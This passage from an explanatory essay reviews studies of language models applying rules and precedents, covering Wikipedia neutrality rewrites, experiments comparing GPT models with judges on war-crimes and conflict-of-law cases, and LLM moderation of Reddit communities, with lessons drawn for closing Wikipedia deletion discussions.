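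No editors took the same test, so these scores cannot be used to measure how far the models fell short of an experienced editor. The "correct" label was one editor's judgement at one moment, and the models did not see the rest of the article. An editor's rewrite counted as neutral even if another editor would have changed it again. In earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37 per cent of the time.

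### Corrections that went too far

Ashkinaze and colleagues then gave GPT-4 200 biased sentences and had it neutralise each one in four ways, for 800 rewrites in all. They compared the words it removed with the words the Wikipedia editor had removed:

recall = words both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words both removed ÷ words the model removed

If an editor deletes only "unfortunately" from a sentence and a model deletes that word and three others, recall is 1 ÷ 1, or 100 per cent, and precision is 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. In the experiment, recall averaged 79 per cent and precision 37 per cent, so GPT-4 usually deleted what the editor had deleted, along with much else. Not counting very common words, it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about four for the editors. GPT-4 mostly added words, whereas the editors mostly cut them.

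Half of the prompts told the model to change as few words as possible. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, this instruction led the model to make fewer unnecessary changes but miss more of the necessary ones. Precision rose from 37 to 47 per cent, while recall fell from 77 to 67 per cent.

Many of the extra changes were harmless fixes to grammar and style. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found no invented facts, but they often found unnecessary hedging and balancing of two sides. One rewrite changed a photographer's description from "noted" to "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which breaks the policy just as much.

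In another case, the researchers thought the model had applied the policy better than the human editor. An article said that a naturopathic clinic "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is more confident, and one of the AI rewrites used "claims to treat". The human edit was poor, but the AI version is debatable too, because the prompt had told the model to avoid wording that implies how believable a statement is, and "claims to" implies doubt.

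The researchers showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by AI and one by a Wikipedia editor, without revealing which was which. The participants chose the AI version as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and as more fluent 61 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that polished prose influenced the neutrality ratings. Because the raters were not Wikipedia editors, their preference is better evidence of what readers like than of what the community's rule requires. In Wales's test, too, the answer read well, but editors found it badly flawed when they compared it with the policies.

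### Neutral tone and neutral substance

The experiment covered only biased wording, but Wikipedia's neutrality policy also governs which views an article includes and how much space it gives them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study that used LLMs to compare Wikipedia with an AI-written rival, drew an eight-part definition of neutrality from the policy. Some parts concern tone, such as avoiding judgemental language, while others concern substance, such as presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones.

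A text can be neutral in tone but not in substance. An article about the radio station might spend six paragraphs describing a listener's complaint in even language and only two sentences on the station's 40 years of programmes. No single sentence would need correcting, and only someone who knew the sources could see that the proportions were wrong. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) considers models trained on editors' past corrections well suited to assessing tone, and separately urges caution about assuming that LLMs can evaluate neutrality.

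Closing statements can fail in the same way. "Editors expressed a range of views on the quality of the sources" sounds calm, but it conceals that nobody answered the objection to the history book. Adding hedges is especially dangerous in a closing statement, whereas an unnecessary "some argue" in an article is only clutter. Changing "consensus to delete" to "many participants appeared to favour deletion" alters the result and could give the losing side grounds for an appeal.

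### Knowing the text and knowing the practice

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is from a related task. *BAIT* (2026) tested how well six current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, could identify the cognitive biases a news article might trigger in its readers. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 without examples and from 0.64 to 0.69 with ten examples. Two human annotators compared with each other scored 0.745. Current models can therefore come close to human agreement on a subtle judgement about language, though none identified an article's exact set of biases more than 13 per cent of the time.

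That makes the 2024 accuracy figures a poor guide to what a model can do now, but the finding that quoting the policy hardly helped may still hold. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reworded its prompt, partly to check that its definition of neutrality did not favour Wikipedia, and 86 per cent of the LLMs' ratings stayed exactly the same. Quoting the policy may add little because models have already absorbed it from their training data, which includes Wikipedia, or because they rely on a general idea of neutrality whatever the prompt contains.

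Some of the mistakes in Wales's test concerned things Wikipedia has written down, such as its rules on press releases and the differences between notability, verifiability and due weight. A current model that looked up the relevant pages should get most of this right, as the Slashdot commenter expected. It is harder to know how editors apply a rule when the page leaves the details open. The notability guideline, for instance, sets no fixed number of sources, but an editor on Wikipedia's *Administrators' noticeboard/Incidents* (2023) explained that in practice a new article usually needs at least two or three independent ones that cover the subject in some depth. Someone who had read only the guideline could quote it correctly and still give a newcomer false hope that an article with too few sources would be accepted.

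The obvious way to teach a model this practice is to show it decided cases. Ten examples made little difference to accuracy in 2024, but in *BAIT* ten raised DeepSeek-V4's score by 22.5 points per article and Claude Opus 4.8's by 17.1. Three were too few for most models. Like retraining, examples help only after editors have decided some cases under the current rule.

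## Language models as judges: precedent, sympathy and the purpose of a rule

Courts also work from written rules and past decisions, and legal scholars have tried to measure how much each affects a judge. This is hard to do with real cases because they differ in too many ways. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same case file, change one detail and see whether the decision changes. Researchers first did this with human judges and have since given the same files to LLMs.

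### One appeal in four versions

Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of general staff, supported the Bosnian Serb army while it was attacking Muslim civilians. In 2011 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The tribunal's appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2013. They held that the prosecution had to prove he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes, and had not done so.

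In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) a version of this appeal with an invented defendant. The judges had 55 minutes to read the briefs, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and to uphold or reverse the conviction.

The researchers varied two details. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's attitude has any bearing on whether he committed the crime. The earlier decision was either one in which the tribunal required proof of specific direction, which supports reversal, or one in which it did not, which supports the conviction. Two details with two settings each make four versions:

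| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | Law: uphold. Sympathy: reverse | Both: reverse |
| Unsympathetic defendant | Both: uphold | Law: reverse. Sympathy: uphold |

Researchers can distinguish a judge who follows the precedent from one who responds to the defendant only in versions of a case where law and sympathy conflict. Legal scholars call the first approach formalism. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to policy, morality and personal preference, whatever reasons they give in their written opinions.

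### What moved the judges and what moved the model

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students at elite US law schools, given the same case, followed the law instead.

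In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the case under nearly identical conditions. Like the students, the model followed the precedent and disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was. A check on numerous other LLMs largely confirmed the result. A Tech.co news report, *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, says GPT-4o followed the law over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the students. It also says a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time, but its wording is too vague to compare that figure with the 45-point gap.

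The contrast between the model and the judges seems less sharp when compared with a larger experiment. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the war crimes case to 299 judges in seven countries.

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | None detectable | 45 points |
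| Judges in seven countries | 5 to 6 points | 9 points |
| US law students | Strong | No strong effect |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None |

The 9-point gap just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 299 also include the US judges, who make up about a tenth of the total. If their gap was 45 points, the gap among everyone else was only roughly five. With about thirty US judges, 45 points is an unreliable estimate of how much sympathy affects judges. Sympathy probably does affect them to some extent, since earlier experiments point the same way. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, judges were more willing to strike down a jail's strip-search policy when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when it was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover every inmate.

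The judges' indifference to precedent also needs some qualification, because the precedent for reversal in the US experiment was weak. The tribunal had defined aiding and abetting in a way that would have cleared the defendant, but it had not discussed the definition at length, and the outcome of that case had not depended on it. A judge who gave the precedent little weight may have read it well. GPT-4o gave it great weight, which Posner and Saran count as applying precedent correctly, but the model could equally have failed to account for how little the earlier court had committed itself to. For the other six countries, Spamann and colleagues added a much stronger precedent, a disguised copy of the real 2013 ruling on the same facts. Judges who read it still upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the contrary decision.

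The contrary decision was also real. In 2014 another panel of the tribunal's appeal judges rejected the 2013 ruling at length, so the tribunal's precedents conflicted. The researchers edited the 2014 decision to hide the conflict, and each participant read only one precedent. The experiment therefore measures whether a reader follows a single past decision. It doesn't test how a reader handles two conflicting decisions, which is the problem Wikipedia's closers find hardest.

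### Asking the model to judge like a person

In their working paper, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide as the human judges had, with "no success". Their Columbia Law School blog summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), describes some of the attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

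The same summary, which Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, concludes that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts are not enough to support that. Posner and Saran have since suggested two other explanations. Developers may have built in guardrails that favour the rule of law, or the model may naively believe the "official story" that judges follow the law and never make it. The second explanation fits the failed prediction rather well. If judges leave the defendant out of their written reasons, as the federal judges did, a model trained on those reasons has little evidence that the defendant mattered.

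### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Critics of *Judge AI* pointed out that few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran (2026) deliberately chose a routine case for their second replication, in *Silicon Formalism*. A passenger sues the friend who was driving when she was badly hurt, and the court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

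Which law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test that calls for judgement, and its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers chose the experiment's materials so that this would be the state where both people lived.

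| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, making one a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer. That gives eight versions.

GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, chose the legally correct state every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment were right 52 per cent of the time, close to chance for a choice between two states. Sympathy affected neither GPT-5 nor the judges. Some older LLMs, which did not reason step by step before answering, scored slightly below the judges, so the ability to choose the correct state reliably is fairly recent.

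The judges' score of near one half is compatible with a shared habit as well as with confusion. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which reports the original experiment, found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and Posner and Saran call the rulings rather random. But Klerman and Spamann's own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, adds that judges applying the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident anyway. Judges who always did that would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, for a score of exactly 50 per cent. The real judges were less uniform and leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs.

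The "correct" answer under the standard is also less certain than it looks from the score, because a test of the most significant relationship gives a judge discretion. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who chose the other state may have been exercising that discretion. They also point out that the two courts' laws differ in content as well as in form, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of having a standard rather than a rule. GPT-5's perfect score does show that its answers depend on the details that matter. Its answer reversed when the accident was moved across the state line or the trial to another court, but not when the paramedic was turned into a drug dealer.

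### Vehicles in the park

A defendant's remorse is irrelevant to both the wording and the purpose of the law on aiding and abetting, so a model that disregards remorse could be either good or bad at recognizing what a rule is for. To test that ability, researchers need cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict.

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, where a judge can apply the rule as it stands, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where the judge has to consider something besides the words. Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. His example was a working army truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal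 in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to decide whether the rule forbids it without asking why the park has the rule.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* describes an experiment on Hart's question, in which Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects count as vehicles. Its answers agreed reasonably well with people's. The experiment tests whether a model uses a word the way people do. Fuller's truck raises a different problem, because everyone agrees that it is a vehicle.

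To separate the influence of a rule's wording from that of its purpose, experimenters write short stories about a rule with a stated purpose and ask participants whether each character broke it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* describes a story about a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the wording and the purpose, and a visitor with clean bare feet violates neither. A visitor in brand new shoes violates only the wording, and a visitor with muddy bare feet violates only the purpose. Comparing answers across the four cases shows that people rely on both wording and purpose, and that other features of the situation strengthen the influence of one or the other.

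When researchers gave some of these stories to LLMs, the models' answers correlated very highly with people's. So the models were responding to more than the wording of the rules, despite what the word "formalist" might suggest. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), though, repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from a group of people.

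A high correlation can hide that difference. Suppose 95 per cent of people think the dirty boots break the rule, 60 per cent think the new shoes do, 40 per cent think the muddy feet do, and 5 per cent think the clean feet do. Suppose a model classes them as violations in 100, 90, 10 and 0 per cent of its runs. These invented figures have a correlation of 0.90, yet people are fairly evenly divided over the new shoes, while the model almost always finds a violation. Anyone who used its answers to judge how people read the rule would miss that disagreement, and deletion discussions often end in disagreement.

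The number of rules a model reads at once can also change its answer. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports a test with 57 rules, in which models judged whether a scenario violated a given rule. The models found fewer violations when the prompt included all the rules than when it included only the one being judged. Some of this leniency may be sensible, since one rule can qualify another. It is still awkward for Wikipedia, because whoever writes the prompt decides whether the model reads the notability guideline alone or with the policies that temper it.

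### Good judging or blindness

One favorable interpretation of Posner and Saran's results is that the models do what judges promise to do. A person should not lose in court for being unlikeable. The federal judges' reliance on sympathy for the defendant was especially hard to justify because they did not disclose it, so nobody could have argued against it on appeal. Consistency also means that two people with the same case get the same result.

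A study of criminal sentencing offers some support for this view, though less than it appears to. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every LLM's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study takes as a sign of greater accuracy. But a model could stay close to the average by giving the usual sentence for the crime, without using any information about the offender. If four judges give 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, their sentences differ from the average of 5 by a mean of two years, while a model that answers 5.5 differs by half a year.

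In the unflattering interpretation, the model is consistent because it cannot see when a rule has gone wrong. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote a passage from the *Judge AI* working paper in which "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", since people can depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. The working paper adds that GPT-4o decided as students do, and that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one. Posner repeated the point in a lecture in April 2026, asking the audience whether they would want law students as judges, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

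The argument from students is weak. Students lack experience, tact and knowledge of how courts work, but they can still be better than judges at ignoring a fact they have just learned to ignore. The experiments also contain little evidence that the judges showed the wisdom attributed to them. If a law is too harsh on people who supply armies, it is too harsh on the unrepentant ones as well. In the car accident case, the judges departed from the law about half the time without favouring the more sympathetic party, so mercy does not explain those departures either.

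Norton describes a more convincing kind of judgement. When the law compels a result she dislikes, she says she will "hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling binds her, and she might urge that court to reconsider. This makes her disagreement public, so other people can answer it.

Other critics object to how a model reaches its answer, whatever the answer is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect prediction of what a good judge would decide would be the product of correlations among patterns in legal texts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls interpretation by LLM "an attractive facade with nothing behind it", because a judge's opinion gets its legitimacy from reasoning forward from the sources to a conclusion. In the lecture, Posner makes the related point that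 the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

But the reasons the federal judges gave did not show what produced their decisions either. Researchers discovered the defendant's influence only by changing who the defendant was. They can repeat this test on a model as often as they like, so hidden influences should be easier to find in a model than in a person, who cannot forget a case and decide it again.

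On this evidence, ignoring how sympathetic a party is counts as a strength in an adjudicator, and the claim that models overlook a rule's purpose is mostly unproven. The shoe stories are evidence against that claim, but they are only a few lines long and state the rule's purpose outright. In the invented radio-station case, the editors disagree about what the notability guideline is for. None of the experiments here tested a model on a long case file with a disputed purpose.

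### Where precedent does not bind

GPT-5's indifference to sympathy is the finding that applies most directly to Wikipedia. An article's author may argue for keeping it because it took a month to write, or because its subject is a small charity doing good work. Neither fact bears on whether independent sources have covered the subject, so the closer should disregard both, as GPT-5 disregarded sympathy for the paramedic.

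Following precedent closely is poorly suited to Wikipedia, where past deletion discussions are only evidence. No model in the experiments was told to treat the earlier decision that way, and GPT-4o followed the one precedent it received, even when it was weak. If a model did the same on Wikipedia, a participant could steer the result by citing only the case that helped their side. In the radio-station discussion, that would be the first AfD, in which editors kept a similar article before the guideline changed.

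Spamann and colleagues suggest that precedent can settle a case for human judges when everyone understands what the earlier decision stood for. This is partly why every American court followed the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. That decision itself cited more than a hundred precedents, none directly on point. Most arguments from precedent on Wikipedia also rely on decisions that are not directly on point. When editors dispute whether a relay station resembles one that makes its own programmes, they are disputing what the old decision stood for.

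Models are also less consistent when a case has no built-in right answer. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. Some of the models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half the cases, even on the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Those models are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But "significant coverage" is a standard, and a perfect score on a standard with a designed answer is weak evidence of how a model would apply one that editors still argue over.

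Participants on Wikipedia may also set a rule aside, since "Ignore all rules" is itself a policy. A model that followed every written rule would therefore have to take arguments for exceptions seriously. GPT-4o's handling of sympathy suggests a model might not do this. It had been told to consider sympathy, but it mentioned it only to dismiss it as irrelevant under the ordinary law. A closer who dismissed a well-argued exception in the same way would be misapplying policy, even if the result followed the guideline's wording.

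The realist judge is no better as an example for closers. A closer who bent a rule for reasons that no participant gave would be casting a supervote, as would one who enforced the letter of a guideline after participants had agreed, with reasons, that it should give way. Judgment about when to bend a rule has to come from the discussion. A model's lack of that judgment is therefore less serious here than it would be in a court, provided the model can recognise it in what other people wrote.

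Norton warns that a judge who consults an LLM may rely on outside information that the parties never had a chance to rebut. A model closing an AfD brings such information from its training, and the participants cannot tell which parts of it affected the result.

Every judge and model in these experiments also had to pick a side, whether that meant upholding or reversing a decision or choosing between Kansas and Nebraska. None could answer that the arguments were too evenly matched. Posner told his audience that for a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Wikipedia's closers can also record "no consensus", and none of these scores measures whether a model would use that option when appropriate.

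## Forum moderation by written rules and past cases

Each judge in the war crimes experiment read one earlier decision, but moderators of a busy online forum can draw on thousands. Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write their own rules and remove comments that break them. Researchers can use Reddit's records to test whether a model decides better with rules, past cases or both.

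A moderator judges a comment directly, while the closer of a discussion reports what its participants concluded. A model that agrees with moderators has therefore shown some skill at applying rules and precedents, but not at working out what the participants in a debate concluded.

### Learning from other communities' removals

Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their automated tools, then built a new tool, Crossmod. It combined many classifiers trained on a large collection of past removals by moderators in many communities, not on any community's written rules. Crossmod flagged likely violations for moderators, who decided what to do.

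Researchers tested Crossmod on simulated live conversations from two large subreddits. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) reports that moderators would have removed 95 per cent of the comments that Crossmod flagged and nobody had moderated. Moderators evidently miss a lot, though they may also be more willing to agree with a flag than to remove the same comment unprompted.

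Borrowing other communities' decisions works well for widely shared norms, but a model needs the local rules for a community like r/RoastMe, where users post photographs of themselves and invite insults that most subreddits would remove.

### Giving a model the written rules

Kumar and colleagues wrote a GPT-3.5 prompt for each of 95 subreddits, containing the subreddit's description and comment rules. They sampled 1,000 comments from each subreddit, 500 that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. The model had to output whether it would remove each comment, which rules the comment broke, and why.

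In the median subreddit, the model's decisions matched the moderators' 63.7 per cent of the time. Moderators had removed 83 per cent of the comments the model flagged (its precision), but it flagged only 39.8 per cent of the comments they had removed (its recall).

GPT-3.5's accuracy reached 81.5 per cent on r/movies but fell to 41.7 per cent on r/AskHistorians and 38.5 per cent on r/askscience, where it caught 11 per cent of the removals. Moderators of those last two forums often need outside knowledge to tell whether an answer is good enough. The accuracy figure for r/askscience is harder to trust, because a recall of 11 per cent and the reported precision of 87 per cent would give an accuracy of about 55 per cent on an evenly split sample. The sample probably contained many more removed comments than kept ones.

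The wording of a rule made some difference. Across all the subreddits, GPT-3.5 cited 87 per cent of the rules that forbid something at least once, compared with 77 per cent of those that tell people what to do and 71 per cent of those about format. Changing the rest of the prompt had little effect, but median recall fell from 63 to 40 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, with the same prompts and comments. A community that had tested the March version would have had much more lenient moderation by summer without changing any of its rules.

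When Kumar and colleagues ran the model on live comments, its precision fell to 6.2 per cent, mostly because moderators remove so few comments, about 2 per cent on average. If moderators remove 200 of 10,000 comments, a model that catches 40 per cent of those and wrongly flags 8 per cent of the rest will flag 80 removed comments and 784 others, for a precision of about 9 per cent. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were also mistakes by the moderators. In a check of errors on r/worldnews, two raters agreed with the model on 48 per cent of the comments that it had flagged but moderators had left up.

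### Community rules in 2026

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still have this problem. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 13,371 moderation decisions in 1,989 subreddits. Each decision pairs a comment that broke a rule with one from the same discussion that moderators left alone. The model gets the community's full list of rules and must pick the broken one or answer that no rule was broken. Because of the pairing, always answering "no rules broken" would score 50 per cent.

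GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored 57.7 per cent at best. It scored higher on rules that most communities share, with 69 per cent on civility and 63 per cent on self-promotion. On rules about relevance, evidence and low-effort posts, it scored between 43 and 47 per cent, below the program that never finds a violation. Giving it the discussion, the original post and labels for the participants raised its overall score by less than three points.

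One of GPT-5.2's mistakes involved a forum about Santa Monica, California. During an argument over a hotel, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and then called Dell an "a-hole". The moderators had cited a rule against accusing opponents of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, on the grounds that the insult was a personal attack. But the insult was aimed at Dell, not another user, so the model's choice was based on the rude word instead of the accusation.

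The labels in this test have a weakness that matters for precedent. Kachwala and colleagues matched comments from 2005 to 2023 to the rules in force in November 2025, and they acknowledge that some matches may be anachronistic. Three of them checked 100 matches by hand and found 96 correct, but they compared the moderators' explanations with the same 2025 rules, so they could not detect whether a rule had changed in the meantime.

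Smaller models trained on moderation decisions can do better than large ones given only a prompt. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites a study in which such models reached accuracies of 72.5 to 77.9 per cent and consistently beat larger LLMs. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained lightweight models to identify which rule was broken and found that they also worked on communities and rules they had not been trained on.

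The cases that divide moderators are more like those a Wikipedia closer faces. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits and found that moderators disagreed on about one case in seven, including those where a person overruled a bot. Many of the bots were crude keyword filters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics included the string "tren".

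Alipour and colleagues then gave six LLMs the rules and the comment and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 where human moderators had agreed and 0.51 where they had disagreed. With the two outcomes equally common, guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers suggest that more capable models may not be enough and favour sending disputed cases to several moderators or to experienced ones. Their experiment cannot show that more capable models would fall short, because the models tested never saw the conversation around the comment. It is still good evidence that accuracy on easy cases is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones.

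Reddit has gone ahead with LLM moderation. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes tools meant to replace keyword enforcement with judgements about a rule's purpose. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that the tool is optional, that Reddit tested it in over 700 communities, and that moderators choose whether it flags a suspected violation or removes the comment automatically. Flagging divides the work the same way Crossmod does, but with automatic removal, a person sees the decision only if somebody complains or checks the log.

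To enforce a rule's intent, a moderator has to know it, and the written rule may not state it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) observes that communities with the same rule, such as "Be civil", apply it by different criteria, which the wording rarely captures in full. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that a policy given as a prompt cannot completely control what a model does. Past decisions are one possible source for what the rules leave out.

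### How Case Law Grounding works

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) replaced the rules entirely with past decisions. Their method borrows from courts that treat earlier judgments as binding, and either a person or an LLM can carry it out.

The system begins by finding similar cases. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, as BERT did with deletion comments, and the system compares the new comment's list, *a*, with each old one, *b*:

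similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The system keeps the 15 past comments with the highest scores.

Next, the person or LLM decides which of the 15 past comments are precedents. People see them in a list beside the new comment, each with a button to mark it. The LLM gets a separate prompt for each, containing the new comment, the past comment and what the moderator did with it, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". Neither has to give a reason.

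The system then follows the majority outcome among the selected cases. If five led to removal and three did not, the new comment is removed. In a tie, the system adopts the outcome of the tied case most similar to the new comment.

Chen and Zhang compared this with having people or the LLM (a version of GPT-4) decide using the written guidelines. They measured agreement with actual moderation decisions in three subreddits and with the average toxicity ratings, from 1 to 5, that two groups of the public gave posts.

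| Group | Gain for people (points) | Gain for the LLM (points) |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the experiment was small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, differs because its moderators tend to leave doubtful comments up.

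The voting step was essential. After marking the precedents, people also made their own decision, which the precedents did not bind. In the four groups where the method had worked, these free decisions were no more accurate than decisions made from the guidelines, within the margin of error. So reading similar cases did not reliably improve people's judgement, and agreement rose only when the cases they had selected determined the answer. Wikipedia's past decisions do not bind closers, so the result for free decisions is more relevant there.

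### Rules, cases and both together

Chen and Zhang did not test rules and cases together. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) did, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using two models called Jev and Laya. These models read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. They were tested on the PluRule comments and a collection of sentences labelled under 41 Facebook hate-speech policies, and were given the five past cases most similar to the text being judged. The scores measure how often each model picked exactly the right rule or correctly found no violation.

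| Test | Model | Rules alone | Rules and cases | Cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% | 72.5% |
| Subreddits of all sizes | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% | 58.3% |
| Facebook policies | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Six large subreddits | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% | 46.9% |
| Subreddits of all sizes | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% | 47.3% |
| Facebook policies | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% | 22.6% |

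The scores for cases alone, in the last column, are the highest almost everywhere, but they come from an easier task. With rules in the prompt, the model chose from the full list, whereas with cases alone it could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the five cases had broken. On subreddits of all sizes, this led Jev to clear 90 per cent of the comments that broke no rule but identify the broken rule in only 26.5 per cent of those that broke one, compared with 43.9 per cent when it had both rules and cases. A community that mainly wants to catch violations would therefore prefer using rules and cases together, despite the lower score.

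The fair comparison is between the two columns where the model could choose from every rule. There, adding cases to the rules improved Jev's results by 5 to 22 points. Laya improved on the Facebook policies but gained almost nothing on Reddit, so the benefit depends on the model. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) also reports a gain from a different kind of retrieval. Its moderation system's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 82.1 per cent once the system retrieved guidance relevant to each item. That system sorted posts into a platform's own categories, which are probably more uniform than the rules of a thousand communities.

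Mazzoni and Failla also tested adding the text of the rules when Jev already had the past cases, keeping the short list of options. Jev's scores barely changed, going from 72.5 to 71.1 per cent in the large subreddits and from 58.3 to 58.2 per cent across subreddits of all sizes. On the Facebook policies, replacing the policies' names with arbitrary codes raised its score slightly. Jev seems to have matched new comments to old ones and made little use of the rules' content.

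Matching works while the rules stay the same. After a rule change, a model that relies on it would probably lag behind, as would a forecaster trained on old AfDs, but none of these experiments could detect this. Chen and Zhang checked archived copies of the subreddits' guidelines to confirm that nothing significant had changed during the study period. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded rule changes, which cause the most trouble on Wikipedia.

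### One search, one precedent

The invented radio station has two conflicting precedents: an older AfD that ended in "keep", and a newer one about a relay station that ended in "delete" under a tightened guideline. Suppose the older discussion, about a station with its own programmes, reads more like the present one and so has the higher similarity score. Case Law Grounding would then produce these results:

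| AfDs the search returns | AfDs the model accepts as precedents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Older only | Older | Keep |
| Newer only | Newer | Delete |
| Both | Both | Tie, so the more similar case decides: keep |
| Both | Neither | Tie, so the more similar case decides: keep |

In the first two rows, the search has settled a question that the participants were still arguing about. The output would not show this, because a model that receives only one precedent has no conflict to report. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o followed the only precedent it received even though that precedent was weak, so there is little reason to expect a model to check for others.

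In the last row, the model rejects every retrieved case. Chen and Zhang's procedure treats the cases as tied on zero votes and follows the most similar one, so it would keep the article even though the model has just rejected that precedent.

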